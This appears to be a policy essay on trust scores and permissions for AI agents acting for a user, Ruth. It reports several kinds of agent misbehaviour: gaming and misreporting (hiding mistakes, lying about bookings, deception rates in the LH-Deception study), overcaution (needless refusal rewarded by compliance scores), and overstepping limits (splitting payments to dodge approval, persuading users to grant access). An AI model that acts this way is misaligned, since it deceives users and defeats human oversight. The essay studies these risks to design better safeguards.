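- **Requests worded to get a yes.** When simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead. An agent that asks for permission could learn to leave out the drawbacks of granting it.
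- **Requests timed to get a yes.** This is an expectation. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* found that timing changes whether people accept help, so an agent could benefit from learning that Ruth approves everything on the 18:10 train. But the study did not test whether agents learn to do this.
- **Splitting.** This is also an expectation. If Ruth must approve payments over $100, an agent could pay the plumber's $280 bill in three instalments of about $93. It would avoid a request that she might refuse and add three clean actions to its log instead of one.
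- **Less reporting of mistakes.** The booking experiment shows this directly. Agents rewarded for a clean record could be expected to do the same with violations if the issuer learns of them mainly from the agent.
- **Needless asking or refusal.** The booking model sometimes asked for details it didn't need, which postponed the bad news. Needless refusal is a likely result of scoring agents on recorded compliance, because an agent that does nothing breaks few rules. The cost falls on Ruth, whose bill stays unpaid.

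### A supervisor's trust and an agent's deception

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how closely a supervisor's trust follows an agent's honesty over a long project. In its simulation, one AI model does 14 connected tasks for a start-up, from analysing user research to planning the launch. A second model, GPT-5-mini, acts as its manager. After each attempt, the manager gives feedback and updates three scores for its trust in the agent, its satisfaction with the work and how comfortable the collaboration feels. Each score starts at 0 and can range from −1 to 1.

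The agent gets up to three attempts at each task. Before a task, there is a 50% chance of an event that adds pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000. After the project ends, a third model, GPT-5, reads the whole record and marks each attempt as deceptive or not. Xu and colleagues ran 11 models through the project 20 times each. Six of them show the main pattern and its exceptions:

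| Model | Attempts marked deceptive | Manager's trust | Manager's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.5% | −0.21 | 0.16 |
| o3 | 41.4% | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 79.3% | −0.90 | −0.43 |

Models that deceived more often generally earned less trust, with a correlation of about −0.80 across the averages for all 11 models. Part of this correlation was built into the experiment, because the manager was instructed to lower its trust when it noticed deception. Even so, o3 deceived almost twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4 but ended up with more trust. gpt-oss-120b deceived more than twice as often as DeepSeek V3.1, but the manager trusted the two about equally.

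The manager's satisfaction with the work explains these exceptions better than deception does. Across the 11 models, trust and satisfaction correlate at about 0.99. The instructions also linked the two, by allowing poor work to reduce trust and discovered deception to reduce satisfaction. Still, the result suggests that an agent can earn trust by producing work that looks good.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* found something similar with different models and tasks. When AI models rated how far a user would trust an agent, their ratings depended mostly on how well the agent did the work, and changed little when the agent misjudged how far to go without asking. But the trust of the 30 people in the study fell sharply after a single such misjudgement, even though the results were correct, and didn't necessarily recover when the agent behaved properly again. An issuer that uses AI judges may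 therefore give a high trust score to a competent agent that oversteps.

GPT-5's audit also shows why it helps to read whole records. It marked 63.7% of GPT-4o's attempts as deceptive when it could see the entire project, but only 51.1% when it judged steps in isolation. An agent's own claims of compliance could not replace such an audit. After a warning about its citations, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it had "internalized the requirements" and then made the same kind of mistake again.

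In one log, an agent that had been honest but made citation errors became overcautious and refused to produce the next piece of work. The manager's comfort fell sharply, but its trust in the agent rose slightly because the agent was open about not being able to do the task. A score based only on that trust value would have rewarded the needless refusal. This single case doesn't show that agents learn to refuse.

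The experiment had no human managers, and the agents produced only text, so they could not, for example, conceal a failed payment. The definition of deception was strict and included presenting outside information as if it came from the company's own files. Three human annotators checked 155 attempts and agreed substantially with GPT-5, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current agents. The experiment did not train any model to win the manager's trust, so it shows that a manager's trust can fail to match an agent's honesty even without that pressure.

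### Persuasion and consent

If a score rewards approvals, an agent benefits from being persuasive, and AI models are already very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position before and after talking to an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them. The participants weren't told which they were talking to.

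The AI models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions and had chosen the topics. After the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place, its lead was still 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

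The advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information the AI gave. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

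Ruth's approval may partly reflect how well the agent argued for it. Most of the persuasion happened in the conversation before the final request, so the consent record should include both. An auditor could then also check the agent's claims, which Ruth may not have been able to do.

Second, persuasion may wear off before a permission expires. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months, no effect on a new donation was detectable. If an agent talks Ruth into giving it access to her mailbox for a year, she may stop agreeing with the reasons well before the year ends. The study didn't measure how quickly the effect faded in the first days, so designers can't use it to decide how soon an agent should ask again.

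The study doesn't show that consent after persuasion is invalid. A person needs accurate facts and good arguments to give informed consent, and someone who changes her mind because of them has agreed freely. The study also doesn't show that agents try to persuade people without being told to, because the researchers instructed these models to persuade. Williams and colleagues' results are better evidence on that point.

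The stakes were also low, since nobody in the study handed over a password or approved a large payment. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, whereas Ruth has used her agent for months. She might believe it more readily as a result, or she might be more careful because she knows the mistakes it makes.

### How a better score can hide more violations

Many designs reduce human review as an agent's score rises. In a common pattern that Hood describes, a relying party accepts every request from agents above a threshold and sends all other requests to a human. If the score depends on what reviewers find, less review leads to a better score.

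Suppose an agent commits 10 violations in every 1,000 actions. Reviewers check a random half of its actions and recognise every violation they see. The operator later promotes the agent, and reviewers then check only 5% of its actions.

| | Before promotion | After promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per 1,000 actions | 10 | 10 |
| Actions reviewed | 500 | 50 |
| Violations found, on average | 5 | 0.5 |
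| Recorded rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The recorded rate falls to a tenth of its previous level, although the agent behaves as before. If the score subtracted 5 points for each recorded violation, as KavachOS does for each denied call, the average deduction would drop from 25 points to 2.5. The operator could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the promotion had succeeded, and cut the review to 1%.

This also makes it hard to notice if the agent gets worse. If it started committing 50 violations per 1,000 actions after the promotion, reviewers would find 2.5 on average, half as many as before. The agent would have to become ten times worse before the recorded rate returned to its old level.

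An issuer can correct the calculation by dividing the violations found by the number of actions reviewed instead of by all actions. This gives 5 out of 500 before the promotion and an average of 0.5 out of 50 after it, or 1% both times. Issuers should calculate the rate this way when the review is random. If reviewers choose the riskiest actions first, the result will overestimate the violation rate across all the agent's actions.

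The correction removes the bias, but a small sample still leaves the rate uncertain. With 50 reviewed actions, there is about a 60% chance that reviewers find nothing, and the true rate could then still be as high as about 6%. An issuer could pool several months of reviews to narrow this range, but it would take longer to notice a change in behaviour.

The loop can also work against an agent. If the operator reviews everything an agent does after one bad week, it will find all 10 violations per 1,000 actions instead of the 5 it found before, and the agent will seem twice as bad. A better agent can even look worse than another. One that commits 4 violations per 1,000 actions under full review has eight times the recorded rate of one that commits 10 under 5% review.

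Approvals can create the same loop. Once relying parties stop asking for confirmation because an agent's score is high, nobody has the chance to reject its actions. AGTP-TRUST also gives the agent credit for its time in service, so its score could rise because it is older and relying parties ask for confirmation less often.

### Whose interests the rules protect

Even a complete review finds only breaches of written rules. Hood warns that a score based on the issuer's own policies shows only whether the issuer trusts the agent. A sales agent that obeys its operator but misleads a customer is a good test of this warning.

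Suppose an electricity company instructs its AI sales agent to call a two-year contract "our best value" and to mention the $150 exit fee only if the customer asks. Ruth tells the agent she may move house within a year. It recommends the contract, she accepts, and she discovers the fee when she moves.

This agent could score very well under AGTP-TRUST. The company has verified its identity and can prove which software ran. The agent stayed within its scope and budget, Ruth confirmed the contract, and the company cooperates with audits. These facts would support high values for every component except peer reputation, which the draft leaves undefined.

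An agent that told Ruth about the fee without being asked would have disobeyed an instruction. If the issuer counts that as a breach of policy, the more honest agent gets the lower score. Hood's advice against inflated scores is to give no weight to what agents attest about themselves and to publish the method. That wouldn't help here, because the sales agent's score would still be high even if its log were accurate and the method public.

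The high score is accurate for the company, but it is wrong for Ruth, who wants to know how the agent will treat her. One could fairly argue that the company is to blame and the agent only did its job, but the score would still be wrong for her.

Agents don't always follow such instructions. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated events, a chief executive demands an analysis concluding that the product is "10x better than all competitors", although the company's data show the product is behind. GPT-4o replied that the claims should stay grounded in evidence. A customer or investor would want the agent to get credit for that reply, but a score based on obedience would count it as a failure.

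Issuers still need to measure compliance, because many of an operator's rules also protect customers. A spending limit protects Ruth's money, and a ban on sharing her messages protects her privacy. An issuer can sort the rules by asking who loses when the agent breaks each one. The instruction about the exit fee would stand out, because only the company loses if the agent breaks it. If none of the rules costs the operator a sale, they probably do little to protect customers from the operator.

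### When an imperfect score still improves conduct

Despite these problems, people may be better off with scores than without them. Without a score, a bank may choose agents by brand or by how confident they sound, which are also imperfect measures. A score can also discourage bad behaviour even if it misses some of it.

Whether a score helps overall depends on how agents respond to it. Suppose an agent commits 10 equally harmful violations per 1,000 actions, and the issuer's method can detect 6 of them. If the operator improves the agent until only 1 detectable violation remains, the score has prevented 5. People are better off as long as the undetectable violations, initially 4, stay below 9. If each undetectable violation instead does five times as much harm as a detectable one, one extra cancels the benefit.

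RNWY's *AI Reputation Systems* describes a RepuNet experiment in which 20 AI agents played a game where everyone gains if all contribute, but each does better by leaving it to the others. Cooperation fell below 20% without reputations, and participation reached 85% when agents could rate and avoid one another. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and RNWY sells identity services for agents. The game is also much simpler than Ruth's situation, because the players who are harmed can rate the agent and avoid it, while the receptionist and the patient who lost his slot could do neither.

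The training experiments suggest that rewards work best when they depend on checked results, since training on correct answers had fewer side effects than training on an imperfect reward. Similarly, the issuer of a booking agent's score could ask the dentist's practice whether the appointment exists, instead of asking Ruth whether she is satisfied. This would remove the benefit of lying about a failed booking, but it wouldn't catch the lie about Ruth's pain, because that appointment does exist. To catch that lie, the issuer would also have to check what the agent told the receptionist.

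How strictly relying parties select on the score also matters. Screening out agents with clearly bad records is fairly safe, because a small error rarely makes a very bad agent look acceptable. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 agents is much riskier, because its score may result from an unusually large error or from behaviour the issuer never anticipated. Operators also have less reason to tune their agents to the score if points above a passing threshold bring no advantage.

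A score can keep improving conduct only if someone continues to check for violations after the agent has earned a high score. The issuer needs a random sample of the agent's actions that doesn't shrink with each promotion, and it needs to hear from people who neither chose the agent nor approved its actions. Otherwise, an operator can raise the score as easily by moving harm to where nobody checks as by reducing it.

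## How to decide what a score may decide

A relying party should work out what could go wrong with the action an agent requests before looking at the agent's score. Ruth's bank, for example, has to decide whether her agent may pay bills from her account. The agent could be a poor choice for that job despite an excellent score, or safe enough with no score if the bank limits what it can pay.

### A procedure for the relying party

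1. Name the harm and who would bear it. Ruth's agent might pay the wrong company or pay too much, and either Ruth or the bank would lose the money. At the dentist's practice, the main harm might be a false claim of urgency, which would hurt another patient. This step costs a few hours of staff time for each kind of action.

2. Check that the score measures something related to that harm. Mastercard's score estimates whether an agent started a transaction, so it doesn't help the bank judge whether the agent is paying the right bill. If a score measures nothing relevant, the bank should go to step 6 and set the permission without it. The cost is that good agents get no credit for their records.

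3. Ask for the component scores, the number of observations behind each one, and their dates. Hood's format has optional fields for the components but none for the counts, so a value of 0.70 for behavioural history could come from ten actions or ten thousand. Issuers that guard their formulas may refuse to answer, which leaves the bank with fewer scores to choose from.

4. Check that the agent still has the model, prompt and tools that earned the record. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) lists three kinds of update that can call for a fresh legal assessment: a new data source, a new type of action, and less human oversight. The same list works for scores. It also recommends contracts that let a business assess new features separately. A retailer might let an agent check an order's status but want to review a feature that requests refunds. Each review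 delays useful updates.

5. Test whether the score predicts the harm. This is the most expensive step, because it takes months of random review.

6. Set the permission for one kind of action, with an amount and an end date. Narrow permissions take more administration than a general one, and Ruth has to answer more questions.

7. Keep some limits that apply whatever the score. Honest agents will sometimes run into them, and a few legitimate payments will arrive late.

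The cheap steps come first because they can rule out a score before anyone pays to test it.

### How scores become permissions today

Microsoft's AgentMesh divides its scale of 1,000 into five bands. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* describes what agents in each band can typically do:

| Score | Band | Typical permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1000 | Verified partner | Full access, including delegation to other agents |
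| 700–899 | Trusted | Writing data, handling sensitive data |
| 500–699 | Standard | Reading, and writing data that isn't sensitive |
| 300–499 | Probationary | Reading only, with every action logged |
| 0–299 | Untrusted | Blocked, or confined to a sandbox |

In the companion draft, Microsoft sets the default threshold for trusting another agent at 700 and a new agent's starting score at 500. A new agent therefore fails the check until it has built up a record or the other party lowers the threshold.

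The calibration guide also suggests thresholds for particular actions. To send email, an agent needs 700 points in a regulated industry, 600 in an ordinary company and 400 in an internal or experimental setting. But the guide starts a new agent at 600 if someone has verified its sponsor, so in an ordinary company that agent could send email before it had done anything.

The penalty for a violation is also small. Each violation takes 50 points off a compliance component with a weight of 0.35, which lowers the total by 17.5 points. The score then recovers 10 points a day. An agent with 750 points that broke a rule on Monday would still be above 700 and would have its old score back by Wednesday.

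Some of the guide's rules are sensible. It limits gains to 50 points a day and requires seven days of observation before a promotion, so an agent couldn't reach a higher band in one morning. However, Microsoft's documents are inconsistent. The guide uses four components, while the draft uses five. An agent that is idle for two weeks loses about 14 points under the guide but would lose 672 under the identity draft described earlier. A relying party would have to find out which rules a given piece of software follows.

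The guide presents no data showing that agents above 700 behave better than those below it. Raising the threshold keeps out more bad agents, but it also excludes good ones that are new or do little work. With a hard cut-off, agents scoring 699 and 701 get different treatment, although the difference between their scores is probably noise.

#### How old a score may be

Hood recommends maximum ages for scores:

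| What the agent wants to do | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Read or look something up | 24 hours |
| Run a task with no outside effect | 1 hour |
| Change something outside | 5 minutes |
| Delegate with elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Pay | 30 seconds |

The draft also recommends that issuers refresh the scores of agents that make payments at least every five minutes. If an issuer refreshed exactly that often, nine in ten payments would arrive when the score was past the 30-second limit. To meet the limit, the issuer would need to compute each score on demand or every 30 seconds, which is 2,880 times a day.

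Short limits let a relying party react quickly when an agent's score collapses, but payments stop whenever the issuer's service is down, and the issuer may learn when Ruth's agent is about to pay someone. AgentMesh, by contrast, reuses a successful check for 15 minutes by default. An agent whose score collapsed at 10:00 could still pass using its old score until 10:15, unless the other party demanded a fresh check.

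A score that meets the 30-second limit can still be based on old evidence, so the bank should also ask when the agent last made a payment.

#### Graduated authority

Tomašev and colleagues would tie an agent's authority to both its reputation and the task. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, an agent whose reputation is above a threshold could hold standing permission. For high-stakes tasks, it would get access only when needed and only for as long as the task lasts, sometimes after a human approves. If its reputation dropped suddenly, software would immediately cancel its access and any access it had passed to other agents.

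This proposal has not been tested. The automatic cut-off would limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but it would also let anyone who can lower the score interrupt Ruth's payments. An agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as acknowledged in the proposal, so a threshold should apply to its record on tasks similar to the one at hand.

### How to test whether a score predicts

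To test a score, a relying party or an auditor can record every agent's score on one date and then follow the agents for, say, three months. Reviewers who can't see the scores check the same number of randomly chosen actions for each agent, all of the same kind. At the end, the relying party or auditor compares how many agents in each score band broke a rule.

Reviewers have to check each band at the same rate because less review means fewer recorded violations, as in the earlier example of the promoted agent. If they checked 5% of the actions in the top band and 50% in the next, the top band would look ten times as reliable even if the score predicted nothing.

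Now suppose that each band has 200 agents and that, under equal review, 4 in the top band violate a rule, compared with 6 in the next band. The rates are 2% and 3%, and an issuer might advertise that its top band has a third fewer violators. But this result doesn't establish a difference between the bands. If they were equally reliable, chance alone would split ten violators at least this unevenly about 75% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points in the top band's favor to about 2 points against it.

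It doesn't show that the bands are the same, either. With 4 violators in the top band, the next band would have needed 13 or more for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 2% and 3%, an auditor would need about 3,800 agents in each band. Until someone has that much data, the bank should give both bands the same permissions. The bank could still find that the lowest band is much worse than the rest, which takes far fewer agents to show and is more useful to know.

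Two further problems can distort the comparison. First, agents with high scores usually get more authority, and so more opportunities to do harm. If the top band makes payments of $5,000 and the next band only books appointments, the auditor can't compare their violations directly. Second, the bank can't see how the agents it refuses would have behaved. It could let a few of them, chosen at random, make payments of up to $10, and count any losses as a cost of the test.

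Copies of one model can also behave alike, so if all 200 agents in the top band run on the same model, the effective sample is much smaller than 200.

### The case for limits on the action itself

Some agents will arrive without any score. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior leaders, points out that an agent can work through its user's own browser or phone, so a bank sees an ordinary logged-in customer. A valid login shows that someone controls the account, but not that a human made the request.

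Loosemore, a founding partner of Public Digital, therefore recommends limits on important actions, whoever or whatever requests them. When an agent does declare itself, his scheme has the service verify the operator's digital signature, confirm that the person's permission covers this exact action and is still valid, and apply its own limits. If any check fails, the service refuses and gives a reason. Otherwise, it carries out the action and sends the person a receipt.

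His limits include a spending cap, a fresh confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action. They protect against different things:

- A cap limits the loss even if the agent is hijacked. If Ruth's bank allows $180 a month to one company, the most she can lose that way in six months is $1,080. The cost is that an unusually high winter bill will bounce.
- A fresh confirmation can stop a payment before it leaves, but only if the person reads it.
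- A receipt lets Ruth notice a mistake afterwards. It prevents nothing by itself, and she may ignore it.
- Reversal repairs some harm. A bank can hold a payment for a day, which makes every honest payment a day slower. Nobody can make the plumber forget what the agent told him about Ruth's hospital visit.

The value of a confirmation depends on attention, and we can estimate it. Let *p* be the probability that a request is bad, *L* the loss if it goes through, *c* the share of bad requests that the person catches, and *k* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when:

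c × p × L > k

Suppose 0.2% of the agent's payment requests are bad. Each question takes 30 seconds of Ruth's time, which she values at $30 an hour, so asking costs 25 cents. If she catches 95% of bad requests, the bank should ask about payments above roughly $130. If she catches only 15%, as in the earlier example with planted requests, the bank should ask only above about $830. For smaller payments, a cap would protect her better than a question she won't read.

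People's preferences also support limits on actions. *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (Lewis Silkin, 2026) reports that the UK's digital regulators cite a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. Consumers also worried far more about an irreversible, unauthorised payment than about a bad café recommendation. These answers suggest that people would accept more friction before an irreversible step, though the answers describe attitudes rather than how agents behave.

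Loosemore's evidence is strongest for payments, where early schemes already combine signed instructions with restricted means of payment. He says he doesn't yet know whether the approach will work for benefits, health, housing and complaints. There is good reason to doubt that it will, because a false statement to a receptionist, unlike a payment, has no amount that can be capped.

### When there are too many agents to check

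Limits can't replace scores everywhere, because someone has to handle the actions that no simple rule can settle. Tomašev and colleagues stress the need to establish how many agents one expert can oversee reliably without getting too tired. The number of cases may also rise quickly. Loosemore mentions a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them, although people were using that service and no agents were acting alone.

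Suppose a large shop gets 50,000 refund requests from agents every day, and 500 of them are fraudulent. If a careful check takes 33 seconds, which was the median time for the fullest approval screen described earlier, one reviewer can check about 870 requests in eight hours. Checking every request would take 57 reviewers.

With three reviewers, the shop can check about 2,500 requests, or 5%. If it picks them at random, it will see about 25 of the frauds. If it picks the requests from the lowest-scoring agents, and those contain 30% of the frauds, it will see 150. A score that does this is useful even if it is wrong about most agents, because the shop uses it only to choose which requests to check.

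The shop shouldn't spend all its reviews on low scorers, though. If it checked 2,000 low-scoring requests and 500 random ones, it would catch somewhat fewer frauds but could measure whether the score still works. A low score should also lead to a check instead of an automatic refusal, since many low-scoring agents will be honest newcomers.

### Where scores and limits combine

The most developed combination is in Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification for another part of its toolkit. The software first classifies the action and then checks whether the agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is high enough for that class:

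| Action | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Read-only | No minimum score |
| Reversible | More than 0.60 |
| Irreversible | More than 0.95, plus consensus |
| Administrative | No score is enough; a human engineer must attest the operation |

An agent can also get extra authority temporarily, for five minutes by default and an hour at most. For irreversible actions, the agent needs a score of at least 0.85 and an attestation from a sponsor.

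Classifying the action first improves on a single threshold, because an agent can't gain administrative control by raising its score. But the classes depend on whether software can undo the action, which is a poor guide to some harms. For example, every agent is allowed to read, and reading Ruth's mail could expose her medical letters. The specification does deny the lowest class of agents network access, which makes it harder for them to pass on what they read.

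The specification also conflicts with the calibration guide. An email is irreversible once sent, so sending one should require a score above 0.95 under the specification, but the guide allows it at 600 of 1,000 in an ordinary company. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), another Microsoft source, differs even more from the specification. This blog post, published a month earlier, gives agents that score 900 or more full system access and the power to change policies. The toolkit was then in public preview and lets operators configure the thresholds, so a relying party should check the settings in use. It should also test the safeguards because, according to the specification, the reference software records quarantines but doesn't enforce them while agents are running.

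A reasonable rule is to set the outer limit as if the score were worthless, and let the score adjust only what happens within that limit. The bank could decide that it and Ruth can bear a loss of $300 a month. A good score might then reduce how often reviewers sample the agent's payments, or raise the amount the agent can pay without asking from $50 to $100, but it shouldn't raise the $300 limit. This rule gives an excellent agent with years of relevant evidence less freedom than it deserves until a person raises the limit.

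### Who may see, dispute and correct a score

Credit reporting is the obvious model for correcting records. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see their files and dispute errors. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it can't verify. A lender that turns someone down because of a report must say which bureau supplied it.

Credit reports still contain many mistakes. In a study published in 2013, the Federal Trade Commission found that about one in five consumers disputed an error on at least one of their reports and had a bureau correct it. For about one in 20, the corrections changed a credit score by more than 25 points. Regulators have also criticised bureaus for passing a dispute back to the company that supplied the data and simply accepting its answer. With agents, that company could be the operator whose log is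 disputed.

Hood's draft has no procedure for disputing or correcting a score, and the bureaus' 30-day period would be too long for agents. An issuer that refreshed a score every 30 seconds could sign the same wrong score 86,400 times before the deadline.

A workable scheme would give each party access to what it needs:

| Party | May see | May dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Her consent records, the agent's log, the score and its components | Approvals she didn't give, actions outside her permission |
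| The operator | The score and the evidence behind it | Violations recorded in error |
| The bank | The score, components, counts and dates, but not Ruth's messages | Records that don't match its own |
| The receptionist or plumber | Entries about them, with Ruth's private details removed | False statements, misuse of what they said |

The item in the last row is the hardest to provide, because these people may not know that an agent was involved. Every message from the agent could include a link for complaints. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, suggests that organisations register each agent to an owner, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). That would at least give people someone to complain to. An issuer would have to screen complaints for fakes, using the defences against false ratings described earlier.

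The issuer should correct a record by adding an entry that refers to the disputed one, not by overwriting it. It should then recompute the score and notify everyone who used the old one. A signed consent record should stay as it is, with a note that the person it names disputes it. If that person says they never approved a payment, the operator should suspend the permission immediately, because a wrongful pause usually does less harm than a wrongful payment.

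Disputed violations are more difficult. If an issuer removes each one until the dispute ends, operators will dispute every violation. If it leaves them in, a false report hurts an honest agent for weeks. The issuer could leave the entry in, mark it as disputed, and have someone independent of the operator decide within a few days. That person should also ask who caused the violation. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can lose reputation unfairly by carrying out a malicious instruction, and want audits to distinguish such instructions from the agent's own failures. The violation then belongs on the record of whoever gave the instruction, though an agent that should have refused is still partly responsible.

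### Ruth's agent, permission by permission

Suppose Ruth's agent has a score of 850 out of 1,000, based on 10,000 actions. When her bank asks for a breakdown, the issuer says that 9,000 of the actions were opening or sorting emails, 940 were messages to other people, and 60 were payments. The agent's current model made only 12 of those payments. Nobody has tested whether the score predicts anything, and Ruth's approvals are weak evidence because she refused only 6 of 40 planted requests.

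Twelve clean payments can't rule out a violation rate of 20%, so the score of 850 shouldn't decide how the agent handles money. These permissions seem reasonable:

| Permission | Decision | Limit that holds whatever the score |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Allow | Only folders Ruth chooses; no password resets or medical letters |
| Draft messages | Allow | Ruth sends them |
| Send messages about appointments | Allow, to people she already writes to | Times and contact details only; the agent identifies itself as software |
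| Mention her health or claim urgency | Ask each time | Ruth approves the exact words |
| Delete mail | Allow | Ruth can restore anything for 30 days |
| Pay the electricity bill | Allow | One company, $180 once a month, with a receipt |
| Pay other regular bills | Allow up to $50 each | $300 a month for all bills, including electricity |
| Pay someone new | Ask in the bank's app | The bank holds the money for a day |
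| Move savings or sign a contract | Refuse | Ruth does it herself |
| Pass a task to another agent | Refuse for now | None needed while the answer is no |

Reading mail needs tighter limits than it seems to, because anyone who can read Ruth's whole mailbox can read the links that reset her other passwords, and a payment cap wouldn't prevent that. Malcolm (2026) notes for the ICO, in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, that an agent may also gain access to other people's personal information. Ruth can't consent on the plumber's behalf, so her permission should let the agent use his reply only to arrange the visit.

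The 940 messages are better evidence than the 60 payments, but they include the false claim of severe pain, which was logged as compliant. The agent can keep sending routine messages because a wrong appointment time is easy to correct. It should show Ruth anything it writes about her health before sending it, since only she knows whether it is true. She will get perhaps one such request a month, so she has a fair chance of reading it.

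The electricity payment is the easiest to allow. It hardly depends on the agent, because the bank knows the company and the maximum amount, and Ruth can stop the payments in the bank's own app. For a new payee, the one-day hold matters more than asking Ruth to approve, because she tends to approve without reading. The score could eventually raise the $50 limit on other regular bills, but only after the current model has made many more payments and a random review that covers all agents equally has shown that those with higher scores make fewer bad payments.

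The dentist's practice can let any agent book an ordinary slot, because a cancelled booking does it little harm. Before the practice moves another patient for an urgent case, the receptionist should phone Ruth and ask how bad the pain is. The call takes two minutes, and the receptionist should make it even if the agent's score is 1,000.
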